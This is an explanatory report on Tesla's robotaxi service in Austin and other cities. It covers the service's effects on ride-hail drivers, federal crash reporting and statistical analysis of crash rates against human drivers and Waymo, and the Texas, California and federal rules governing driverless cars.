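Gridwise, a company that collects data from drivers, found that robotaxis had hardly affected ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix as of April 2025. But in the last quarter of that year, drivers across five robotaxi cities, including Austin, completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, according to Gridwise data reported by Quartz. Gridwise Analytics (2026) described this as nearly twice the national rate of decline, and found that hourly pay was falling in three of the five cities while rising nationwide.

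Hourly pay for Austin's rideshare drivers fell 5.3% between July 2024 and July 2025, while national pay rose 1.0%, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Tesla's service was only a few weeks old at the end of that period, so it could not have had much effect. Waymo, which had arrived in Austin earlier in 2025, is a more plausible cause, but a rise in the number of human drivers could also reduce each driver's pay.

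Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2024. The share of the fare that companies such as Uber keep fell by 17.6% in the five robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. In Austin, it fell by 18.4%. Average bonuses in the five cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, although other incentive payments fell by $0.23. In San Francisco, where robotaxis are common, drivers earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier.

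Uber and Lyft may be paying more to keep drivers from leaving. But higher quarterly earnings don't show that robotaxis are good for drivers, because earnings can also rise when people work longer hours, or when some drivers quit and the others pick up their trips. Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities. The data also end in June 2026, before nearly all of Tesla's growth.

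### How much work the cars replace

In June, Tesla's driverless cars could have displaced almost no drivers. They covered 380,000 driverless miles across three cities between late January and late July, or about 14,700 a week. At 20 miles an hour, that is 735 hours of driving a week, the work of about 18 people on 40-hour weeks. Tesla almost certainly employed more people to run the service than it displaced, particularly while many cars still had an employee on board.

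Lambert reported that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in a single week in mid-October, enough to keep about 550 full-time drivers busy. At $23 an hour, those drivers would have earned roughly half a million dollars that week. By early December, the cars were driving 1.6 million miles a week nationally, equivalent to the work of about 2,000 full-time drivers, though it is unclear how many of them would have been in Austin.

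These figures measure driving time, not lost jobs. Human drivers also spend time waiting for requests, so the same rides would have occupied more drivers than the driving time alone implies. But some riders would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home, especially when Tesla's fares were low. Many ride-hail drivers work part-time, so the loss is likely to appear first as fewer trips for many drivers.

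The service creates some jobs too. In April Musk said the robotaxis were using Tesla's existing charging stations and service centers but would eventually need their own. Tesla has since filed plans to spend more than $2 million on a "robocar" wash and chargers at an Austin service center, Insurance Journal reported. It also planned a 35,000-square-foot hub in the Dallas area where staff would clean and check the cars every day. Waymo lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards among the hundreds of jobs it says it brings to each city.

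The service will probably need far fewer of these workers than it would have needed drivers. If cleaning a car takes 20 minutes a day, 1,300 cars need about 75 full-time cleaners. Adding 135 remote staff makes 210 people, not counting mechanics, charging crews and supervisors. Some of the new workers may be former ride-hail drivers, since Tesla looks for that experience in remote operators.

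## What the crash record shows

Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes to the federal government for the period from July 2025 to September 2026. Three of them injured someone, according to the published accounts, and many happened while the Tesla was stopped or moving slowly. Per mile, the driverless cars have probably been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. But they haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they are as safe as Waymo's cars, and conclusions about deaths would require even more.

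### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules. The order took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla's service opened, so the same rules have applied to all of the service's crashes.

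The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It applies if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over, whether or not a monitor was in the car.

A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to a hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed a tow. It must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is below that amount, the company has to report the crash only if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

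This makes the reports somewhat lopsided. If another driver bumps a robotaxi and does $900 of damage, the company can usually leave the crash out, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but it has to report the crash if the robotaxi does the same damage to a parked car.

For Level 2 systems, such as FSD in a customer's car, companies have to report only severe crashes, so a scraped curb can appear in the crash record for a robotaxi but not for a customer's Tesla.

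Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Companies don't have to disclose how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's guide to the data, therefore warns that the totals aren't adjusted for mileage. Any crash rate for Tesla combines these crash reports with mileage from another source, usually Tesla itself.

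### What the redactions hid

For nearly a year, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the description of every robotaxi crash. No other operator of automated cars did this. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the descriptions were published, because competitors could use them to judge its progress. In mid-May 2026 it refiled the reports with the descriptions public, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported.

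The crash descriptions mostly helped Tesla. They were much less damning than Dan O'Dowd, who founded a group that campaigns against unsafe software, had suggested. He had said that Tesla was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is," according to Fortune (2026).

For example, in September 2025 a pedicab (a bicycle taxi) clipped the mirror of a Tesla that was waiting at a red light, but Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, written before the release, stated that the Tesla had hit a cyclist. That same month, another driver reversed the wrong way out of a parking aisle and into a Tesla. The article listed this crash as a "rear collision while backing".

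In July 2025 an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi, and the robotaxi's monitor later sought medical care for pain. Tesla added the injury and the hospital visit to its report five months after the crash, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). It's unclear when Tesla learned of them. The order requires a company to update its report by the middle of the month after it learns of such information.

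### The first 17 crashes

The 17 crashes that Tesla described in May took place between July 2025 and March 2026. All were in Austin and involved Model Ys with a monitor on board. At least six of the cars also carried passengers. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reprints the descriptions and sorts the crashes by who made contact. The Teslas' average speed was just under six miles an hour.

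| What happened | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0 to 6 mph | One monitor, who sought medical care |
| The Tesla hit something while the software was driving | 7 | 1 to 27 mph | None |
| The Tesla hit something while a remote operator was driving | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | One minor injury, no hospital visit |

In six of the eight crashes in the first row, the Tesla was standing still. Drivers rear-ended it at red lights and stop signs, and a turning city bus scraped it with a bicycle rack. Electrek notes that Waymo's cars have the same kind of crash and asks whether overly cautious driving contributes. The Tesla in the July 2025 injury crash had stopped in a turning lane and then crept forward at two miles an hour, which may have led the driver behind to expect it to go.

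The seven crashes in the second row are better evidence about the software. The cars hit two curbs (one after a puncture), a wooden electrical pole, the side of a parked tow truck, a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, and a metal chain across a parking lot entrance. The fastest crash, at 27 miles an hour, involved a dog that ran into the road. The Tesla braked and steered away, and the dog ran off afterward.

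Unlike the reporters' test rides, these crashes provide some evidence about the cameras. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped. That is plausible for the pole, which the car hit while reversing at one mile an hour, because carmakers fit ultrasonic parking sensors to prevent such collisions. A thin chain is harder for any sensor to detect.

In the July 2025 remote-driving crash, the software didn't move the car forward, so the monitor asked for help. The remote operator turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, although other reports put Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat in July 2025.

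### Crashes in cars without monitors

Tesla reported its first crashes in cars without monitors for May 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, has the most recent count. It lists 24 such crashes through September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The other 19 of the 43 crashes happened with a monitor on board.

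Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes from May, and the monthly totals suggest that none of the three cars had a monitor:

- In Houston, a car needed help to leave a dead-end street. The remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at two miles an hour.
- In Dallas, a car turned into a parking lot at five miles an hour and hit a thin metal chain. An Austin car had made the same mistake eight months earlier.
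- In Austin, a construction truck stopped abruptly in front of a Tesla on a narrowed street and then reversed into it.

In June, an SUV reversed into a Tesla carrying a passenger in an Austin parking lot. Tesla described its car as coming to a stop, but another field in the same report lists the car as "Backing".

Tesla's next filing, covering mid-June to mid-July, listed two crashes. In both, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla with no passengers. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, presents the month as a milestone, but the cars probably drove only a little over 100,000 miles without monitors in that time. In the service's first months, Tesla's cars caused about one reportable crash per 100,000 miles. At that rate, they would cause no reportable crashes in roughly a third of months with that mileage.

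By the end of September, remote operators had crashed five robotaxis. Tesla doesn't file crash reports for interventions that go well, so every remote intervention mentioned in a report ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Five crashes is still a striking number for something Tesla calls a last resort. The 43 crashes came from roughly three million miles of driving. Even if remote staff drove 1% of those miles, which is surely too high an estimate because they drive at 10 miles an hour or less, they crashed about once every 6,000 miles, though they take over in the most awkward places, such as dead ends and construction sites. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

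Cybercabs were also in eight crashes in the two months after their launch in Austin, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno. Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about five miles an hour. The two that injured people happened at higher speeds, during tests with a test driver on board.

For Tesla's robotaxis without monitors, crashes seem to have grown more slowly than mileage, contrary to Motorhead's claim that robotaxi crashes have grown faster. By Motorhead's count, these cars' total mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to nearly two million by the end of September. They had nine crashes in roughly the first 400,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the rate fell by more than half, from about one crash per 44,000 miles to one per 107,000. Chance could explain some of the fall,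 and late reports may still add to September's count.

### One crash every 57,000 miles

Tesla had reported 14 crashes as of February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL and Fortune both divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get the best-known figure for Tesla's crash rate, one crash per 57,000 miles.

With so few crashes, chance has a large effect on the result. Statisticians usually treat crashes as independent events that follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how much such counts vary. If the true average over 800,000 miles were 7.7 crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 14 or more. If it were 23.5, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 14 or fewer. These two averages mark the ends of the 95% range:

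800,000 ÷ 23.5 ≈ 34,000 miles per crash

800,000 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 105,000 miles per crash

The cars were in 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles, or one every 83,000 miles, with a range of 56,000 to 130,000. This overlaps a good deal with the range for the miles driven with monitors, so there is no sign that the cars crashed more often after the monitors left.

EVXL and Fortune both used a rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. From that rate, Fortune concluded that Tesla's robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people. Fortune also gave a figure of four times, based on Tesla's estimate that Americans have a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

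Both comparisons are flawed, mostly in ways that make Tesla look worse than it was. The 14 Tesla crashes include a scraped curb, a clipped mirror and a tap from a scooter, and few human drivers would call the police about any of those. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 60% of crashes that only damage property. Allowing for this reduces the human figure from 500,000 miles per crash to about 200,000, the adjusted number Electrek used. Even this probably leaves out many of the minor contacts that a robotaxi company has to report.

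This method can be misleading. Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers are, but by the 500,000-mile standard they would appear five times as dangerous. That comparison divides Waymo's 271 million driverless miles by the 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, which gives very roughly one crash per 100,000 miles. In Austin, 34% of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

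The 229,000-mile figure has a different weakness because it is an indirect estimate. According to Tesla's method for its safety reports, the company first used a federal sample of crashes that required a tow to estimate how often American vehicles are in serious crashes. It then multiplied that rate by the ratio of minor to serious collisions among Teslas with human drivers.

The national figure also covers every kind of road, including rural highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while the robotaxis drove on Austin's streets. Waymo estimates from police records that human drivers on the Austin streets where its cars operate have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, including an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Counting only reported crashes, the rate is 2.2 per million miles, or one per 450,000 miles. Police-reported injury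 crashes alone are therefore more frequent on those streets than all police-reported crashes are nationally.

The monitors bias the comparison in Tesla's favor. They could stop a car before it hit something, so the cars might have crashed more often without them. Electrek considered the record especially bad for this reason.

Counting only injury crashes avoids most of these problems, because companies must report any alleged injury that meets the order's other conditions, and the human rate is adjusted for unreported crashes. At 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had 2.6 in 800,000 miles, compared with Tesla's two. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so Tesla's true rate could have been anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to nearly three times as high. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of MIT, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether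 a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash, and that was true of Tesla in February.

### "Zero notable incidents"

When Tesla announced its 380,000 driverless miles on 22 July, Elluswamy told investors there had been "zero notable incidents". He said any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Compton also quotes him as saying the results proved critics of Tesla's sensors wrong: "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras."

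The statement about stationary cars was wrong if the Dallas and Houston cars had no monitors, as seems likely. One car had driven into a chain, and a Tesla employee had driven the other into a tree stump. Electrek had reported both crashes two days before the call. Neither crash hurt anyone, so they may not have counted as "notable", which Tesla didn't define.

Even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would be weak evidence. If crashes of some kind happen at a constant average rate, the chance of having none is:

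chance of no crashes = e^(−rate × miles)

The chance of seeing no incidents falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by the miles equals three. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that after a number of miles with no incidents, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by that number. For Tesla, three divided by 380,000 is about one per 127,000 miles. At that confidence level, the claim ruled out a rate of one notable incident per 100,000 miles, but not one per 200,000.

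Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin average one injury crash about every 308,000 miles. At that rate, they would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

The rule also gives the distance Tesla would have to drive without a particular kind of crash before it could be 95% confident of beating human drivers. The first three rows use Waymo's estimates for Austin. The last uses the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

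| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.25 | 0.9 million |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opens | 2.32 | 1.3 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

Comparing death rates takes so many miles because deaths are rare. Average American drivers would have about a 30% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. At the 1.6 million miles a week that Tesla's cars were driving in early December, covering the required 250 million miles would take three years, or less if the fleet keeps growing. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, including 50.7 million between April and June 2026 according to Lambert, so it passed 250 million only that spring.

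Safety researchers rely mainly on counts of injuries and airbag deployments, which give results much sooner than counts of deaths. These are imperfect substitutes, since a system that avoids ordinary crashes could still cause a rare fatal one.

### Tesla's safety report

Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October 2026 and now updates the figures weekly. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short AI-written item on a Chinese technology site, summarizes the report. The cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by 18 October, and Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla calculated from police data that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over the same distance.

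DoNews lists California among the states covered, which is odd because Tesla's cars there have human drivers. The total still appears to include only driverless miles, because nearly two million miles through September plus two and a half weeks at early October's pace comes to about 3.1 million.

Tesla's estimate for human drivers also seems reasonable. Waymo's rates for human drivers in Austin would give ten injury crashes and seven crashes in which airbags deployed over the same distance, so Tesla is measuring itself against a slightly tougher standard.

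If the report is right, it is much stronger evidence than the July claim. Drivers who averaged nine injury crashes over that distance would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none. By the rule of three, Tesla's injury-crash rate would be at most a third of the human rate.

But Tesla's claim of "no injuries" conflicts with its filings to NHTSA. Motorhead found that one of the driverless crashes in August and September sent someone to a hospital. The federal order covers alleged injuries even if the company hasn't verified them, while Tesla's own report may leave out an injury claim that Tesla doubts. Tesla may also have excluded crashes that happened under remote control or while its car was parked. Readers of the safety report can't tell which of these explanations applies, if any.

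Tesla had little to gain from leaving the crash out. Even with it included, the robotaxis would have had one injury crash where human drivers would have had nine, so they would still be clearly safer. The chance of average human drivers having at most one is about one in 800.

The federal filings run only through September, but they allow a check that depends less on Tesla's definitions. Over a distance equal to Tesla's nearly two million driverless miles, human drivers on the Austin streets where Waymo operates would be expected to have about 6.5 injury crashes. Motorhead reports one for Tesla. The chance that human drivers would have one or none is about one in 90.

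That result depends on which streets the human crash rate covers. Waymo adjusted its Austin figure to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and Tesla's service area is larger and more suburban. If human drivers on Tesla's routes have two injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.25, the chance rises to one in 11, and the result is no longer very convincing. If Tesla published where its cars drive, outside researchers could work out a human crash rate for the same routes.

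### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has published much more about its crashes than Tesla has. It releases the federal report number for each crash, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Its latest figures run through June 2026 and cover five metropolitan areas, including Austin, where they cover 21.1 million miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, all areas | Human drivers, all areas | Waymo, Austin | Human drivers, Austin |
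|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 2.32 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Over the full distance, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures count every crash regardless of fault, which matters because counting only at-fault crashes can leave out those where the car brakes oddly and causes other people to hit it.

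Researchers at Waymo base their benchmark for human drivers on police records of passenger-car crashes on the kinds of streets its robotaxis use, excluding freeways. They adjust for the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most and add an allowance for unreported injury crashes. They make no such allowance for crashes that set off airbags, because there is no good estimate of how many go unreported, or for crashes that cause serious injuries, because police probably hear about most of them. If anything, leaving out these allowances makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

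The method has been peer reviewed, in a paper by Waymo's researchers that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted. The paper covered the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The newer totals come from the same method, applied to nearly five times as many miles.

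Waymo has made much less progress in reducing rear-end collisions. Its cars were in 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. These collisions now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Tesla's cars have the same problem. Better software can keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but it can do much less about an inattentive driver behind.

Waymo's results call for some caution, though the reasons for it don't come close to explaining the 82% reduction. Waymo's own employees did most of the research, although outsiders can check the crash data. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the limits of data from mapped urban roads and to the rarity of catastrophic crashes. Waymo's September claim that it had spared "at least 841 people" from injury also assumes that each of the 841 crashes it avoided would have hurt at least one person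 who would otherwise have been unharmed.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 21 million miles in Austin. Human drivers would be expected to have 3.6 over the same distance. If Waymo's rate were the same as theirs, the chance of it having none would be about 3%, so 21 million miles was only just enough to show a difference. Tesla's robotaxis haven't driven that far in all their cities combined.

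Tesla has had one crash involving an injury of any severity in nearly two million driverless miles. That is a rate of 0.5 per million miles, almost the same as Waymo's in Austin. But the 95% range for Tesla's rate runs from almost zero to 2.8 per million, so its cars could be safer than Waymo's or could have injury crashes five times as often.

Data from Tesla's more recent driving should narrow that range considerably. The 10 million miles that Kothari reported in December would produce about five injury crashes at Waymo's Austin rate and about 33 at the human rate. Federal reports on the October and November crashes were still incomplete in early December.

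## What Texas and federal law require

Tesla did not need a new permit or have to show its crash record to anyone in Texas before it sent cars without monitors across the Austin area on 3 June 2026. Texas authorizes a company to run driverless cars anywhere in the state, and the company then chooses where they go. The City of Dallas had asked the state to require crash histories from operators. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replied that it had no power to do so in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the document in which it adopted its rules and answered comments on them.

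### The laws of 2017 and 2025

When the service opened in June 2025, Texas had few rules for driverless cars. The Texas Legislature's 2017 *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles* allowed a car to drive itself with nobody inside as long as it could obey traffic laws, had a recording device, complied with federal law, and was registered and insured. Neither the car nor the company needed prior approval.

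The 2017 act also barred cities and state agencies from regulating self-driving cars. Supporters argued that carmakers needed "regulatory certainty" to test in Texas, according to the House Research Organization, which analyzes bills for the state House.

In 2025 the Texas Legislature kept the ban on city rules but passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver to get an authorization from the DMV. This law was more contested and passed the House 96 to 42. Companies had to comply from 28 May 2026, 90 days after the agencies' rules took effect. Operating without an authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

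The same law exempted self-driving cars from the requirement that ride-hailing vehicles have four doors, removing an obstacle for the two-door Cybercab.

### Why a larger area needed no permit

An authorized company has 30 days to report any material change in the information it gave the state. In 2025, Austin asked the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to treat a major change in a system's "operational design domain" as material. The domain is the set of conditions, including places, in which the maker designed the system to drive. The department refused because the statute does not list the domain among the things a company must report. A company would have to report a change in the domain only if it affected one of the company's signed declarations or its plan for emergency services.

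Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), dated 27 April, covers far more than Austin. It describes the system's domain as all public roads, including freeways and rural roads, at any hour and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. At the time, however, Tesla allowed cars without monitors only in a small part of South Austin, and riders reported in September that the cars still avoided highways. The plan describes what Tesla designed the system to do, and the company can run a much smaller service without telling the state.

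The June expansion did not depend on the new rules, which had taken effect only six days earlier. Tesla could have expanded in the same way under the 2017 act.

Austin did get the DMV to add a few words making clear that a company must report every car it adds, which is why outsiders can follow the fleet's growth in the state registry. The company has 30 days to report each car, so a new one can apparently carry passengers for up to a month before it appears there.

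### What Tesla had to declare

An applicant gives the DMV its contact details and the identification number, year, make and model of each car. It must also submit a signed statement that every car:

- can comply with traffic laws
- has a device that records data for use after a crash
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including federal safety standards
- can reach a "minimal risk condition", which means coming to a stable stop, if the driving system fails
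- has a Texas registration and title
- carries the required insurance

The safe-stop requirement is the main technical addition to the 2017 list. The applicant must also certify that it has given a plan for emergency services to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which includes the state police.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve any complete application. There is no fee, and the authorization never expires, according to the agency's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. When a member of the public suggested that self-driving cars should have to pass a driving test, the agency answered that it had no power to require one.

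It is less clear whether Tesla had to register cars that still carried monitors. The law applies to cars "without a human driver". It defines a human driver as someone in the car who controls all or part of the driving, and it counts watching the road as part of driving. A monitor who watches the road with a stop button within reach may meet that definition. If so, Tesla could leave those cars off the registry, which would be consistent with the city's higher count.

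Austin also asked the DMV about remote driving. It replied that someone who controls a car from elsewhere is not a human driver under the law, because they are not in the car. Tesla therefore can't avoid the authorization requirement by having its staff drive the cars remotely.

### Is it Level 4 in Texas and Level 2 elsewhere?

The application does not ask for an SAE level. Austin wanted applicants to disclose it, but the DMV said it couldn't require that. Applying still implies that a company's cars are capable of Level 4 or Level 5, because the state issues authorizations only for such cars. In its plan for emergency services, Tesla describes the robotaxi as having an "SAE Level 4 automated driving system".

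Tesla tells regulators that the system in customers' cars is driver assistance, which is Level 2. An SAE level describes what a system's maker designed it to do, not how well the system does it. A Model Y can therefore have a Level 2 system when Tesla sells it and a Level 4 system when Tesla runs it as a robotaxi, as long as the robotaxi can stop itself safely without a driver.

Elluswamy has said that the difference between the two versions is mainly legal. If they are nearly the same, either the software can't handle its own failures and the Texas declaration is wrong, or it can and Tesla is understating what customers have, perhaps out of caution or to keep responsibility with the driver.

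The service's growth since June makes the declaration more plausible. Calls to remote staff don't disprove it, as long as the car can stop safely before help arrives. But Texas relies on Tesla's word that the cars can do this and has not tested whether they can do it every time.

The distinction also affects who gets a traffic ticket. The person at the wheel of a customer's car is the driver, but Texas law treats the driving system as the operator of an authorized robotaxi, and the ticket goes to the company.

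### When the state can suspend an authorization

The DMV can suspend an authorization immediately if a company fails to report a change or ignores a request for a current document. By rule, the company has five days to answer such a request. The DMV must promptly lift the suspension once it receives the document.

Suspending a company for unsafe driving is much harder. The DMV has to find that a car is not in safe condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious bodily injury". This means death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or long-lasting loss of a bodily function, as the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) explains to police. The procedure then has several steps:

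1. The DMV sends the company its evidence and gives it a reasonable time to fix the problem.
2. If the company fixes the problem and certifies in writing how it did so, it keeps its authorization.
3. Otherwise, the DMV decides to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and the DMV has another ten to complete it.
4. The penalty takes effect after the review, or on the 11th day if the company didn't ask for one. The company can then request a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

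A car that the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) considers dangerous could therefore keep carrying passengers for weeks. When Dallas asked for a way to suspend operators quickly, the DMV pointed to its power to demand current documents within five days. That power works against a company that doesn't reply, but one that signs the same declaration again on time can keep operating while the slower procedure continues.

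The DMV also interprets the law as giving it power over individual cars, not a whole fleet. That power is better suited to a mechanical fault than a software fault, which every car with the same version would share, though the agency could presumably name all the affected cars in one notice.

Most of the problems that riders and reporters have described, such as long detours, bad drop-offs and scraped curbs, fall far below the threshold for action. The public has been able to send complaints to the DMV since 28 May, when the rules became binding. The agency wants reports of serious dangers and leaves ordinary traffic violations to state and local police, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

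### What police and fire crews receive

The plan for emergency services has to explain how to reach the company's staff while a car is operating, how to tell whether it is driving itself, and how to move or tow it. The statute requires Tesla to provide the plan but doesn't require the plan to be approved for Tesla to get the authorization.

Tesla gives police and fire crews phone numbers that its staff answer around the clock. If a crew reports a closed street, Tesla keeps robotaxis at least 1,000 feet away from it for about an hour, or longer on request. To stop a robotaxi, an officer pulls up behind it with lights and siren on. The car should then park, flash its hazard lights at twice the usual speed, lower its front windows and connect the officer to a Tesla employee.

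If the car is blocking the road, the employee can try to move it remotely. If that fails, a uniformed officer can hold a badge up to a camera on the side of the car and ask for permission to drive it.

That could be slow in an emergency. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that after a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer took over a self-driving car and drove it into a parking garage within 90 seconds of arriving. An officer couldn't do the same with a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* reports that crews may have to push the car and turn its front wheels by hand. Tesla warns them that pushing it in the wrong mode can overheat the motor and may give them an electric shock.

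Austin asked the DMV to require hands-on training for emergency crews before a launch, a 24-hour contact, and a label on each car with a code linking to the plan. The agency said it could not require any of these. Tesla provides the contact and the code anyway, and the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page links to Tesla's plan and those of its competitors.

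### Austin's role and the speeding complaint

Since the city can't set rules, it collects what data it can and talks to the companies. Before the launch in 2025, city employees were still waiting for details from Tesla, and a spokesman for Austin's transportation department told Fortune (2025) that the city could not make the company provide them. Austin later asked the DMV, also without success, to specify which information companies must give cities, such as routes, crashes and local fleet sizes.

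Companies have reason to cooperate, since they need the police to know how to handle their cars. Tesla met with emergency crews and transportation staff in Dallas before it launched there, according to the City of Dallas' *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services*. Austin police lieutenant William White told Reuters in May 2026 that Tesla was generally responsive and had had no major crashes or traffic citations in the city.

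White objected that the cars drove about five miles an hour over the speed limit. When Tesla argued that keeping up with traffic was safer, White replied that the police would never "advocate that you program your vehicles to speed".

Riders had filmed the same behavior on the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (2025) describes one car reaching 35 miles an hour just after a 30-mile-an-hour sign and another going 39 where the limit was 35. Herbert Ong, a YouTuber riding in the second car, called its speed "perfect" because it matched the traffic.

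Tesla has since written something close to this policy into its plan for emergency services, which states that its cars adjust their speed "to the flow of traffic". Tesla also had to declare to the state that the cars can comply with traffic laws. Both statements can technically be true, because a car that can obey the speed limit may still have software that lets it go faster. White can object to the policy, and the police can write tickets, but the city can't order Tesla to change it.

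### California requires permission first

In California, a company needs state approvals before it can offer driverless rides. Tesla lacked them in the spring of 2026, and its cars in the Bay Area have human drivers. Casey Blaine, a Tesla lawyer, told California regulators in November 2025 that the cars' software needed a human driver, and she has acknowledged that the service there does not qualify as driverless. According to Insurance Journal, officials at both agencies involved said in June 2026 that Tesla had still not taken the steps needed to offer driverless rides.

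Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticized the small Texas fleet, noted that Tesla sells the California rides through the same Robotaxi app. He accused the company of "telling two diametrically opposed fictions" about its technology. This is a fair criticism of the marketing, since a rider in San Francisco could easily think the service is the same as the one in Austin. It is less convincing as a criticism of the legal filings, because Blaine openly told the regulators that the Texas software was different.

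California can also withdraw its permission. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, lost its operating permit after one of its cars struck and injured a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors eventually closed the business. A company that loses its California permit has to satisfy the state before it can resume, while Texas has to make its case before it can stop a company for unsafe driving.

Musk has blamed regulators for the slow rollout. Regulation helps explain why Tesla has no driverless service in California, but not why it had only a few dozen cars in Texas in June, because hardly any Texas rules restricted the service when it launched there a year earlier.

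### Federal law and the launch videos

No federal agency had to approve the expansion either. NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) quotes a statement from the agency that it "does not pre-approve new technologies or vehicle systems". NHTSA can investigate vehicles once they are on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect or a violation of the standards.

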